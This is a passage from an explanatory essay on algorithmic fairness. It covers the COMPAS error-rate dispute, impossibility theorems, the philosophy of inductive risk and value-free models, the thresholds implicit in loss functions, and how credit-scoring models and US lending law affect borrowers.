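According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica's dataset mistakenly included too many people with new arrests, which raised the overall re-arrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake changes the figures Northpointe relied on but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so it doesn't explain the disparity ProPublica reported.

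### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' measures are mathematically linked. Let b be a group's base rate. Let PPV, short for positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people who have the outcome. Let FPR and FNR be the false positive and false negative rates. Then

FPR = [b/(1 − b)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

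This follows from counting people. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 0.5, 500 people will have the outcome. A model with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 flags 60% of them, or 300. These 300 make up 60% of everyone it flags, so it must also flag 200 people by mistake. The other 500 people in the group won't have the outcome, so the false positive rate is 200/500, or 40%.

In a second group with a base rate of 0.3 and the same PPV and FNR, the model correctly flags 180 of the 300 people who have the outcome and wrongly flags 120 of the other 700, so the false positive rate is 17%. To raise that rate to 40% without changing the FNR, the model would have to wrongly flag 280 people instead of 120. Only 39% of the people it flagged would then have the outcome, compared with 60% in the first group. When base rates differ, an imperfect tool with the same PPV in both groups can't also have the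 same false positive and false negative rates in both.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, without any threshold. They consider three conditions. The scores should be calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't. Call these two averages s₁ and s₀. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate, so

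b × s₁ + (1 − b) × s₀ = b

which rearranges to

(1 − b) × s₀ = b × (1 − s₁)

If s₁ and s₀ are the same in two groups with different base rates, this equation can hold for both groups only if s₀ = 0 and s₁ = 1, which means prediction is perfect. They also proved that meeting all three conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The result applies to any way of assigning risk scores, so replacing the algorithm with a judge who estimates risks would not avoid it.

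The mathematics takes the recorded outcome as given. For COMPAS, that outcome was a new arrest. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the recorded base rates will differ even when behaviour doesn't. Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, and police arrest 90% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other. The recorded base rates are then 36% and 24%. A score that is perfectly calibrated to these records overstates the difference between the groups, so calibration can't show that a tool measures dangerousness fairly.

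### The price of equal error rates

An institution can equalise false positive rates by using different thresholds for different groups. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates a calibrated score for group A, with a base rate of 50%, and group B, with a base rate of 30%. At a threshold of 50% for everyone, the false positive rates are 26.7% in A and 9.3% in B. Lowering B's threshold to 30% raises its rate to 26.9%, almost equal to A's. But this helps nobody in A, and it flags many more people in B who will not have the outcome. By Chouldechova's formula, the share of flagged people in B who have the outcome falls from about 69% to 54%. Raising A's threshold instead would flag fewer people in A, but it would also miss more of those who will have the outcome.

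Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how much such adjustments would reduce public safety. They trained a new model on records of 3,377 Broward County defendants and assumed that the court would detain 30% of them before trial. Under that assumption, detaining everyone whose estimated risk is above a single threshold, regardless of race, prevents as much violent crime as possible. For each of three fairness conditions, they compared this rule with the safest rule that met the condition.

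| Condition | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants | Detainees whom the single threshold would release |
|---|---|---|
| The same share of each race detained | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| The same share of each race detained among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

The single threshold also has a drawback, because it would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, the figures are 32% and 14%. Its defenders can reply that it holds everyone to the same standard, which is also a form of equality.

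The estimates compare each rule with the safest possible one, not with what judges do now. Narayanan (2025) cites a 2018 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and others in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*. In that simulation, a prediction model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, while also reducing racial disparities. If gains of that size are realistic, a court could accept a fairness condition and still have less crime than before. The conflict between safety and equal error rates matters most once a court has made the improvements that serve both.

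Calibrated scores and a single threshold don't guarantee fair treatment either. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant and detains anyone with a risk score of 30% or more. In both races, 20% of defendants reoffend. The official uses prior arrests to give Black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores this information for white defendants and scores them all at 20%. The scores are calibrated for both groups and the threshold is the same, yet only Black defendants are detained. To detect this, an auditor would have to look at how the official produced the scores.

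### Are unequal error rates unfair?

Error rates matter because predictions affect how people are treated. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which a high-risk rating leads to a longer penalty. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between two groups is the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a higher-risk COMPAS rating added twelve months, then among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants. If a high rating led to help instead, the group with more false positives would get more of it.

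The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that fairness does not require most of the proposed statistical criteria. In his main example, people hold coins marked with their exact chance of landing heads, and an algorithm makes predictions from the marks. In a version with simpler numbers than his, room A has ten coins with an 80% chance of heads and ten with a 20% chance, while room B has ten at 60% and ten at 40%. The algorithm predicts heads for every coin above 50%. About ten coins in each room will land tails, including two in room A and four in room B that the algorithm predicted would land heads. The false positive rates are 20% and 40%, although the algorithm used everyone's true chance and ignored which room they were in. It is hard to see what anyone in room B could complain about. Hedden's example rules out every criterion he examined except calibration within groups.

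Risk scores differ from these coins because nobody knows a defendant's true chance of reoffending. People in one group may look harder to predict only because designers collected less useful information about them, and they could fairly complain about that. The coin example shows that error rates can be unequal without being unfair, but a court would still need to find out whether this is true of the risk scores it uses.

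*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) also argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. ProPublica's counts illustrate one weakness. Suppose police in Broward County had arrested another 1,000 harmless Black people, and COMPAS had rated them all low risk. The false positive rate for Black defendants would have fallen from 45% to 29%, even though the 805 people with mistaken ratings would have been treated no better and 1,000 more people would have been arrested for no good reason.

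In 2020, Hellman defended comparing error rates, arguing that measures like Northpointe's concern what an official should believe about someone with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns how the official should act. She therefore compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group. In ProPublica's data this ratio is 805 to 532, or 1.5, for Black defendants and 349 to 461, or 0.76, for white defendants. A court that accepts twice as many false positives for each false negative in one group may be giving less weight to that group's liberty. Hellman treats the difference as a reason to suspect unfairness but does not claim that it proves unfairness.

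That caution is right, because error counts also depend on base rates, as they did in Philadelphia. A court could weigh the two errors identically for everyone and still produce different error ratios across groups. But the court would have to show that base rates explained the difference, and Hellman's comparison gives people grounds to ask for that explanation.

Narayanan calls it "effectively a category error" to ask whether an algorithm is fair by looking at its statistics alone, because fairness belongs to the whole system of institutions and people that makes the decision. If ProPublica had found equal error rates, he points out, people could still have objected to jailing anyone for a crime they had not committed. In Kentucky, for example, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants when courts introduced a risk assessment tool. The tool was no more biased than the judges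 had been, but judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in mixed urban ones. An audit of the tool's error rates would not have revealed this difference between judges.

He and his textbook co-authors still regard the statistics as diagnostics that can reveal a discriminatory system, but not as constraints for an algorithm to satisfy. Such statistics have sometimes led to changes. Durham's police, for instance, altered HART after concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods.

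Narayanan believes that democratic politics should settle how much disparity is acceptable, because scholars can produce a definition of fairness to support almost any answer. His example is Amazon, which offered free same-day delivery in selected neighbourhoods in 2016 and said it chose them based on cost and efficiency. Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in a chosen neighbourhood. No formula can determine how far a retailer should go to offset the effects of past segregation. But leaving such questions to politics puts minorities at risk of being outvoted, and Narayanan notes that redistributive policies remain unpopular with the American public.

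## Can designers stay neutral by reporting only probabilities?

If politicians or judges should decide how bad each error is and how much disparity is acceptable, designers might hope to leave those questions to them and report only probabilities, such as how likely someone is to reoffend. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can divide the work this way, and most of their arguments also apply to decision algorithms.

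### The doctor, the vet and the vaccine

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists make ethical judgements as part of doing science. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accept it. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Scientists should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

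Philosophers now use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of harm from accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson applies the idea to a program that detects people in images. An accuracy of 70% would be annoying but tolerable in a system that switches on office lights, but a self-driving car needs near-perfect accuracy.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and leave decisions to the people who have to make them. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, retells Jeffrey's example of a polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A doctor is deciding whether to give it to a child, and a vet is deciding whether to give it to a monkey.

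Suppose there is a 3% chance that the vaccine contains active virus. If the doctor thinks giving a contaminated dose is 99 times as bad as withholding a safe one, the threshold for withholding the vaccine is 1%, so the doctor should withhold it. If the vet thinks it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, so the vet should use it. A scientist who declared the vaccine safe or unsafe would mislead one of them, but both can use the 3% figure.

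For a decision algorithm, Jeffrey's proposal means that the designer supplies a calibrated risk score and an accountable official sets the threshold. Northpointe's guide for users of COMPAS describes a similar arrangement, in which the tool helps with the initial assessment and practitioners then interpret the result and make, carry out and evaluate a plan. Johnson notes that a judge could use the same score to decide on bail or to choose who gets help to avoid reoffending. A false positive does very different harm in those two decisions, as it did in Philadelphia, so there is a good case for keeping the probability separate from the threshold.

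Jeffrey was less confident that scientists should only report probabilities than people who cite him tend to suggest. According to Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning*, Jeffrey's main point was that accepting hypotheses is not a scientist's job. He thought this seemed to lead to the probabilities-only view, but wrote that the view had "great difficulties".

### Is reporting 3% also a decision?

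Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that 3% is the right degree of confidence, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of confidence isn't an act of acceptance. Someone can be 60% sure that it will rain without first deciding to accept that they are 60% sure.

That seems right about a person's own confidence, but less so about software. People chose the model's records, features and loss function, and different choices would have produced a different probability. Johnson raises the possibility that programs could come closer than human scientists to an ideal reasoner who only updates probabilities as evidence arrives, but she leaves open whether they could do this without relying on values. Even an ideal reasoner needs starting probabilities, and someone has to supply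 them for a program.

Heather Douglas, another philosopher of science, argued in 2000 that scientists run inductive risks when they accept a method, a set of data or an interpretation, as well as when they reach a final conclusion. Such choices also affect risk scores. Suppose a court has records of 1,000 past defendants, of whom 200 have a later conviction and another 100 have a later arrest with no recorded outcome. The average risk is 30% if the designer counts those arrests as reoffending, 20% if the designer counts them as no offence, and 200/900, or 22%, if the designer leaves those 100 people out. An official with a threshold of 25% would flag the average defendant only if the designer had counted the arrests as reoffending. Each score would be calibrated to its own version of the records, so a calibration test wouldn't reveal the designer's choice to the official.

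The designer could report all three figures and let the official choose. This would work for one choice, but a model depends on many, and letting the official set the threshold takes only one of them away from the designer. Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues that tools for predicting reoffending contain values in much the same way as human decisions do, because designing them requires trade-offs. In Sterkenburg's summary, Biddle finds such trade-offs in how designers frame the problem, choose data, balance accuracy against explainability, define fairness, choose the form of the output and decide how much to disclose.

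The form of an algorithm's output can introduce value judgements. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* accepts that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion, partly because of the form in which scientists have to communicate their results. Durham's HART, for example, gave custody officers one of three risk levels instead of a probability, so its output already reflected how the force weighted the errors.

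### The thresholds inside a loss function

A designer who reports percentages from undisputed records must still choose a loss function. Mathematics can show exactly what judgement that choice contains.

A designer who wants probabilities trains the model with a proper scoring rule, a loss function whose expected value is lowest when the model outputs the true probability. Squared error is one, because the mean minimises it and the mean of a yes-or-no outcome, coded as 1 or 0, is its probability. Log loss, which designers commonly use to train neural networks, is another. If the model outputs a risk of q, the log loss is −log q if the event happens and −log(1 − q) if it doesn't, so a confident mistake produces a very large loss.

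Both rules weight the losses of decision-makers with different thresholds, although they look neutral because a model can't improve its expected score by reporting anything other than the true probability. The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no outcome is a weighted mixture of such losses, and Andreas Buja and colleagues developed the result in 2005.

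To see how this works, take an official with a threshold of c, and scale the two error costs so that they add up to 1. By the threshold formula, a false positive then costs c and a false negative costs 1 − c. Imagine one such official for every possible threshold, all using the same model, which reports a risk of q. If the event happens, the officials with thresholds above q have made a mistake, because they didn't flag the person. If it doesn't happen, the officials with thresholds below q have made one. Let w(c) be the weight that the scoring rule gives to the official with threshold c. The total loss is

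∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc, from c = q to c = 1, if the event happens

∫ c w(c) dc, from c = 0 to c = q, if it doesn't

With w(c) = 2 at every threshold, these come to (1 − q)² and q², which is squared error. With w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)), they come to −log q and −log(1 − q), which is log loss. Squared error weights all thresholds equally, while log loss gives more weight to those near 0% and 100%. Log loss gives the 9.1% threshold, which corresponds to a 10:1 cost ratio, three times the weight of the 50% threshold, and it gives the 1% threshold about 25 times that weight.

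These weights affect the probabilities whenever a model can't fit everyone. Suppose 400 people fall into four groups of 100, with true risks of 2%, 14%, 50% and 64%. To make the tool easy to understand, the designer limits it to three different scores, so two of the groups have to share one. The table shows the two best options.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the group with a true risk of 2% | 8% | 2% |
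| Score for the group with a true risk of 14% | 8% | 14% |
| Score for the group with a true risk of 50% | 50% | 57% |
| Score for the group with a true risk of 64% | 64% | 57% |
| Total squared error | 62.76 | 63.02 |
| Total log loss | 190.4 | 187.0 |

A designer who minimises squared error will choose Tool A, and one who minimises log loss will choose Tool B. Both tools are calibrated. For example, Tool A gives a score of 8% to 200 people, of whom 2 + 14 = 16, or 8%, reoffend.

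An official with a 10:1 cost ratio would flag everyone above 9.1%. With Tool B, the official would flag the group at 14%, as that ratio requires. With Tool A, the official would miss this group, because it shares a score of 8% with the safest group. An official who detains only people with a risk above 60% would need Tool A, which identifies the group at 64%, because Tool B gives nobody a score that high. Neither official can recover the lost distinction from the scores, so the designer's choice of loss function has already favoured one of them.

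The choice of loss function matters less as models become more flexible and datasets grow. If the designer allows a fourth score and has enough data, both loss functions lead to 2%, 14%, 50% and 64%. In general, squared error and log loss agree if the model can represent the true probabilities and the data are unlimited. Real data are finite, and designers often have good reasons to keep a model simple, so the two can still differ in practice.

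Buja and colleagues also suggested that designers could tailor the weights to the thresholds that matter for a particular use. This remedy is sensible, but it changes Jeffrey's division of labour, because someone has to ask officials about their thresholds before training the model.

### When the costs are part of the training

Karaca argues that value judgements enter many models more directly than this. In one example, a bank trains a model whose only outputs are "accept" and "reject". The modeller has to set one cost for turning away a customer who would have repaid and another for accepting one who will default. A bank that cares more about taking financial risks than about security makes the first cost higher, while a cautious bank makes the second higher, so they get different models from the same records. Karaca thinks this conflicts with Jeffrey's view, because modellers optimise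 such a model for its intended use from the beginning. A model of subatomic particles is different, since the particles behave the same way whatever anyone uses the model for.

Jeffrey could answer part of this by saying that the bank could instead estimate each applicant's probability of default and consider the costs afterwards. Karaca shows that anyone who builds a model with only yes-or-no outputs must judge the costs, but a bank doesn't have to build that kind of model.

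In another respect, Karaca leaves more room for neutrality than Douglas does. On Karaca's account, measuring how well a model fits test data is purely epistemic, meaning that it concerns only what is true, because it just compares predictions with recorded outcomes. This is right once someone has chosen a measure. But Karaca also considers the choice of measure purely epistemic, which is doubtful. For rare outcomes, Karaca favours the F1 score:

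F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 people commit a serious offence. Flagging 25 people gives an F1 score of 0.43, flagging 100 gives 0.41, and flagging 300 gives 0.25. A team that chose among these rules by F1 would flag 25 people, which is best if the two errors are equally bad. If missing an offender is ten times as bad as wrongly flagging someone, the team should flag 100. By choosing F1 as its measure of success, the team would have made a judgement about how bad each error is relative to the other.

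### Do past cases ever settle the next one?

Johnson also argues from underdetermination, the fact that more than one generalisation always fits the same data. Suppose a court's records show that 10% of people with no previous arrests reoffend, 20% of people with one and 30% of people with two. The court must now assess someone with six. The risk is 70% if every arrest adds ten percentage points, but it may be 35% if the effect levels off after two arrests. Both patterns fit the records perfectly, which makes this an extreme form of model multiplicity.

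To make any prediction, the designer has to assume something the data don't establish. Johnson calls such assumptions "canons of inference". The philosopher Thomas Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as standards for choosing between theories. People who think science can be free of moral and political values usually accept that scientists need standards like these, but regard them as epistemic.

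Drawing on the philosopher Helen Longino, Johnson doubts that anyone can keep the two kinds of value apart. A designer who prefers a simple model needs a reason, and Johnson expects that reason to involve the program's purpose and social setting. She also argues that a standard such as simplicity can come to reflect the values of the setting in which it is used. In 1992 US regulators approved the sleeping drug Ambien with the same recommended dose for men and women. The trials had not accounted for average differences in metabolism. Two decades later, researchers found that women had been getting nearly twice the dose they should, and that many still had enough of the drug in their systems the next morning to impair their driving. Johnson thinks the decision to treat men's bodies as the standard case reflected a preference for simplicity, and that this preference brought an existing social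 hierarchy into the science.

The case shows that a simplifying assumption can harm people whom researchers overlook. It is weaker evidence that simplicity can't be an epistemic standard, because the assumption was false and even researchers who cared only about the truth had a reason to test it.

Sterkenburg replied in 2025 that Johnson's reasoning is too quick. The argument from underdetermination goes back to David Hume, who held that nobody can justify expecting the future to resemble the past without already relying on that expectation. If Hume was right, epistemic reasons can't ultimately justify the assumption that each arrest adds ten points. But moral and political values can't either, or they would have solved Hume's problem. A gap in the evidence therefore doesn't show that values must fill it.

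Sterkenburg also describes the epistemic reasons that designers do have. The "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning show that every learning algorithm does badly in some possible situations, so designers have to make assumptions, but they can choose ones they believe are true of their subject. In the example of the six arrests, a designer could look for research on people with long records. Learning theory also gives a general reason to prefer simple models, which people can accept whether or not they share the designer's politics. It is a theorem that if the cases are independent draws from one unchanging source, and the set of candidate models is limited enough, then with enough data the candidate with the fewest errors in training will very probably do almost as well on new cases as the best candidate in the set.

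Sterkenburg gives a real example that involves both kinds of reason, a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. They knew that a feature detector useful in one part of an image would be useful in others, so they designed the network to apply the same detectors throughout. They used squared error for a different kind of reason. Their training method needed a loss function with well-behaved slopes, which a simple count of mistakes doesn't have, but nothing about digits made squared error the only correct choice.

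Sterkenburg accepts that designers need more than epistemic reasons to build a working system. He leaves open whether mathematical convenience belongs with the moral and social values that concern Johnson. He also admits that he reached his clear separation partly by treating the choice of outputs and loss function as part of stating the problem, and that designers of real systems may not be able to keep these stages apart. This is a large concession for decision algorithms, because the loss function determines the decision thresholds at which the model performs well. His criticisms of Johnson concern underdetermination, and he doesn't try to answer the argument from inductive risk, which he says philosophers generally consider the strongest one.

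### Which value judgements should anyone object to?

The claim that values enter a model can be almost trivial, and it doesn't by itself show that they change much or that anyone should object to them. Sterkenburg, following the philosopher Zina Ward, points out that if "value-laden" only means that values influenced some earlier choice, then all of science is value-laden, because somebody thought each project was worth doing. Rudner, Douglas and Biddle make the more substantial claim that designers have to make particular choices that the evidence doesn't settle and that can affect how people are treated. The mathematics of scoring rules supports this claim, at least for models that can't fit everyone.

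Designers have to measure case by case how much a choice matters. Replacing Tool A with Tool B changes what happens to 100 of the 400 people if an official's threshold is 9.1%, but it changes nothing if the threshold is 30%, because both tools then put the same 200 people above it. Designers can train a model with several loss functions and several ways of coding doubtful records, then count the people whose treatment changes. If hardly anyone's treatment changes, those choices leave the score about as neutral as Jeffrey wanted, although the target variable may still be a poor one.

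A value judgement may be a good one even if it changes a great deal. Few patients would mind that a cancer-screening model treats a missed tumour as worse than an unnecessary follow-up test. Johnson concludes that nobody has a duty to make algorithms free of values, since they can't be. She defends James Johndrow and Kristian Lum, who developed a method for removing information about race from predictions of reoffending and left it to policymakers and ethicists to evaluate their definition of fairness. The official with the 10:1 ratio who received Tool A has a better reason to complain. The designer merged the two lowest-risk groups without asking which thresholds officials would use, and the official couldn't tell from the scores that the groups had been merged.

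## What do lending models optimise, and for whom?

A lender that uses a risk score sets its own approval threshold, and its income depends on that threshold. The score usually predicts default, but the lender wants profit. Predicting default, making a profit and leaving borrowers better off are different aims, and a model that serves one can work against another.

### From a credit score to an offer

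In the United States, three private companies called credit bureaus keep records of people's loans and repayments. Scoring systems such as FICO and VantageScore turn these records into a number that ranks people by how likely they are to default. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, note that developers typically count a payment as a default once it is 90 days late. This target treats someone who falls 80 days behind and catches up the same as someone who always pays on time. It also leaves out how much the lender loses.

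The score ranks people but doesn't give a probability of default. A lender can estimate that probability from how often past customers with similar scores defaulted, and from facts the score leaves out, such as income. It then approves applicants whose risk is below a cut-off, and may charge the riskier ones more.

The cut-off follows from the costs, as it did for flagging offenders. Suppose a lender gains 10 on a repaid loan and loses 50 on a default. If the risk of default is p, its expected profit is

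10 × (1 − p) − 50 × p = 10 − 60p

which is positive when p is below 10/60, or 16.7%. Now suppose that the loan is worth 20 to a borrower who repays, perhaps because it buys a car to get to work, and that defaulting does a borrower 40 of harm. The expected gain to both sides together is

30 × (1 − p) − 90 × p = 30 − 120p

which is positive when p is below 25%.

| Default risk | Lender's expected gain | Borrower's expected gain | Total |
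|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| 20% | −2 | 8 | 6 |
| 30% | −8 | 2 | −6 |
| 40% | −14 | −4 | −18 |

Refusing the applicant at 20% saves the lender 2 and costs the applicant 8. At 30% the applicant would still benefit from the loan, but by less than the lender would lose. At 40% both can expect to lose from the loan.

### Low risk and high profit

The safest customers aren't always the most profitable. If a lender loses 50 on each default, a customer with a 5% risk of default who repays early might bring in only 2 in interest, for an expected loss of 0.6. A customer with a 12% risk who pays interest for years might bring in 15, for an expected profit of 7.2. A lender that ranks applicants by default risk rather than expected profit would still prefer the first customer.

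Profit also depends on the price. If the lender in the table charges 15 more, it gains 25 on a repaid loan and the borrower gains only 5. The lender can then expect to profit from anyone with a default risk below 33%, but the loan benefits only borrowers with a risk below 11%. At a 30% risk, the lender's expected gain is 2.5 and the borrower's expected loss is 8.5. People who underestimate their own risk might accept such a loan. A lender that maximises profit can therefore lend too much as well as too little.

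Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) found evidence of mortgage pricing that default risk doesn't explain. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy and guarantee US mortgages, use a formula to charge for credit risk, so the researchers could separate that charge from the lender's own mark-up. Latinx and African-American borrowers paid 0.06 to 0.09 percentage points more on mortgages for buying a home, both from lenders they met in person and from online "fintech" lenders. On a $200,000 loan, that is $120 to $180 in the first year. Bartlett and colleagues consider this consistent with lenders exploiting market power. Forecasting default perfectly would not prevent the extra charge, because it isn't based on default risk.

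### Should a private lender count the borrower's gains?

Many people would answer that a firm should pursue profit within the law. A lender that approved applicants at 20% for their own benefit would lose an average of 2 on each, and its owners or other customers would have to cover the loss. A lender can also measure its own losses much better than the effect of a default on a family. If it took responsibility for borrowers' welfare, it would have to turn away some profitable customers for their own good, which they might resent.

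Flexible prices can close part of the gap even if the lender doesn't care about borrowers. If the lender charges the applicant with a 20% risk of default another 2.5, it breaks even and the applicant still gains an expected 6. Prices tailored to each person could in principle extend lending up to a risk of 25%, the same cut-off as counting outcomes for both lender and borrower. But this works only if the higher price doesn't itself cause more defaults and competition stops the lender from charging more than it needs to.

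A government can also pay for loans that benefit borrowers more than they cost lenders, or press banks to make them. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, US regulators examine whether banks help meet the credit needs of all parts of their communities. Blattner and Nelson find that banks lend more just before these examinations, particularly in the places the Act covers. The pressure changes what banks pursue, even though applicants' risks stay the same.

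The argument for leaving borrowers out of the objective is fairly good when applicants understand the risk and the price reflects the lender's costs. It is much weaker when the lender knows an applicant's risk better than the applicant does and profits from that gap in knowledge.

### Thin files

Blattner and Nelson linked the credit records of 50 million Americans to data on their homes, estimated incomes and likely ethnicity. They then tested how well the credit score VantageScore 3.0 predicted default among mortgage applicants. Their measure was AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

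A less informative score can deny people loans even if it is right on average. Suppose 100 people apply to the lender with the 16.7% cut-off, half with a risk of 10% and half with a risk of 30%. With good records, the lender approves the safer 50. With thin files, it can't tell the two halves apart, so it estimates everyone's risk at 20% and refuses them all. The score is calibrated and the cut-off is the same for everyone, yet 50 people lose a loan that would have benefited them and the lender. Thin files can also get riskier applicants approved. If the two risks were 6% and 22%, the average would be 14%, and the lender would approve everyone.

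A better algorithm doesn't seem to make credit scores equally accurate for all groups. Blattner and Nelson built their own models from up to 219 facts in people's credit reports. Neither training a separate model for each group nor giving disadvantaged groups more weight in the loss function narrowed the accuracy gap much. Differences in what the files contained, such as the number of loans and any past defaults, explained about half of the gap. The researchers estimate that equally precise scores would cut the gap in mortgage approval rates by about half, though this is a rough figure from a simplified market model that leaves out interest rates. The results still suggest that lenders need better information about disadvantaged applicants more than they need better algorithms. Refusing these applicants makes that information harder to get, because people who can't borrow can't build up a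 record of repaying.

### The loans that nobody made

A lender also never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so its data reflect its earlier lending policy. This is another case of what Zhang and Coston call decision dependency.

The resulting error can go in either direction. Suppose 100 people with thin files applied in the past. Loan officers approved the 40 who had steady jobs, of whom 2 defaulted, and refused the other 60, of whom 18 would have defaulted. The records show a default rate of 5%, but the rate for all 100 would have been 20%. If the officers never recorded who had a steady job, a model trained on these records would make the whole group look safe. If the officers had instead refused everyone with a thin file, the model would have no evidence about them.

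Credit analysts call the attempt to fill this gap "reject inference". Blattner and Nelson looked at how rejected mortgage applicants repaid other debts, such as credit cards and car loans. More than 90% of applicants had at least one such debt. Among people with both a card and a mortgage, missing card payments was closely related to defaulting on the mortgage, though the two aren't the same. The researchers also used Community Reinvestment Act examinations, which made banks more lenient for reasons unrelated to the applicants. The extra loans showed how people near the cut-off would repay.

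A lender could learn more directly by approving a random sample of applicants whose risk is just above its cut-off. In the example with a 20% risk, each of these loans would cost the lender an expected 2 and benefit the borrower by an expected 8. A lender that maximises this year's profit has no reason to do this, although one that plans further ahead might.

### Testing the lender's case

Lenders argue that accurate predictions let them approve more people, and that bad loans raise prices for everybody else. The second claim is arithmetically sound. Suppose 90 borrowers each have a 5% risk of default and ten each have a 30% risk, and the lender loses 50 on each default. To break even, it must gain 2.6 on each repaid loan in the safer group and 21.4 in the riskier one. If it can't tell the groups apart, it must gain 4.1 on every repaid loan, so the safer borrowers pay for some of the riskier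 group's defaults.

*The equilibrium effects of asymmetric information* studies this trade-off for policies that delete defaults from credit records. Deletion can benefit defaulters, but possibly at the expense of the non-defaulters lenders now group them with. In 2012 Chile stopped its credit bureaus from reporting the defaults of 2.8 million people. Those who now looked safer to lenders borrowed more, but total borrowing fell by about 3.5%.

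Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020), in *Predictably Unequal?*, tested whether better predictions widen access. They trained an older type of model (logistic regression) and a machine-learning model (a random forest) on 9.4 million US mortgages from 2009 to 2013. Neither used race. The random forest predicted default better, improving R², a measure of fit, by 14%. The researchers then simulated a market in which competing lenders set interest rates that just cover their costs. The table gives each group's average rate as a difference from the market average, in percentage points.

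| | Approved, older method | Approved, machine learning | Rate, older method | Rate, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.4% | 93.3% | −0.108 | −0.123 |
| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% | 91.1% | −0.083 | −0.090 |
| White Hispanic | 85.6% | 86.4% | −0.031 | −0.008 |
| Black | 77.7% | 79.3% | +0.022 | +0.060 |

Approvals rose in every group, and most among Black applicants. But the gap in average interest rates between Black and white non-Hispanic borrowers grew from 0.105 to 0.150 points, an increase of about $90 a year on a $200,000 loan. Newly approved borrowers, who pay high rates, account for only part of the increase. Among people whom both methods would approve, the gap between Black and Hispanic borrowers on one side and white and Asian borrowers on the other still grew from about 0.06 to 0.09 points.

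A more flexible model separates people whom a simpler one treats alike. If a group of borrowers had an estimated default risk of 10%, the new model might put half at 5% and half at 15%. In Fuster and colleagues' data, Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to be among those whose estimated risk fell. Other variables in the random forest might have acted as proxies for race, but that seems to have been a minor factor. Adding race to the older model produced less than 8% of the improvement in R², so most of the gain came from flexibility. Removing every proxy for race would probably leave much of the racial gap in place.

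These results support the lender's claim about access, although the increases are small. They are less reassuring about prices, because the simulation assumes that competition passes every saving on to borrowers. If lenders have the market power that Bartlett and colleagues' findings suggest, they can keep some of the savings. The lender's case is a good reason to let lenders use information about risk, but it doesn't justify charging people more for being unlikely to shop around.

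### What US law now requires

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) dates from 1974 and forbids lenders to discriminate by sex, marital status, race, religion, age and some other characteristics. From 1977, its implementing regulation, Regulation B, also referred to an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. A lender might therefore have to justify a rule that unintentionally disadvantaged a protected group, which limited how far it could optimise a credit model for profit.

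In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed a new Regulation B that November and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It adopted the proposal unchanged in April 2026. Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B has stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for the effects test for disparate impact. Lenders still may not use a neutral-looking fact as a proxy for race if they intend to favour or disadvantage a racial group.

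The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) gives mainly a legal reason for excluding disparate-impact claims. The Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics, and the CFPB says it lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court relied on when it allowed such claims in employment and housing. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the words "on the basis of" do support disparate-impact claims. Reports by both houses of Congress in the 1970s also support this older reading. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows these claims.

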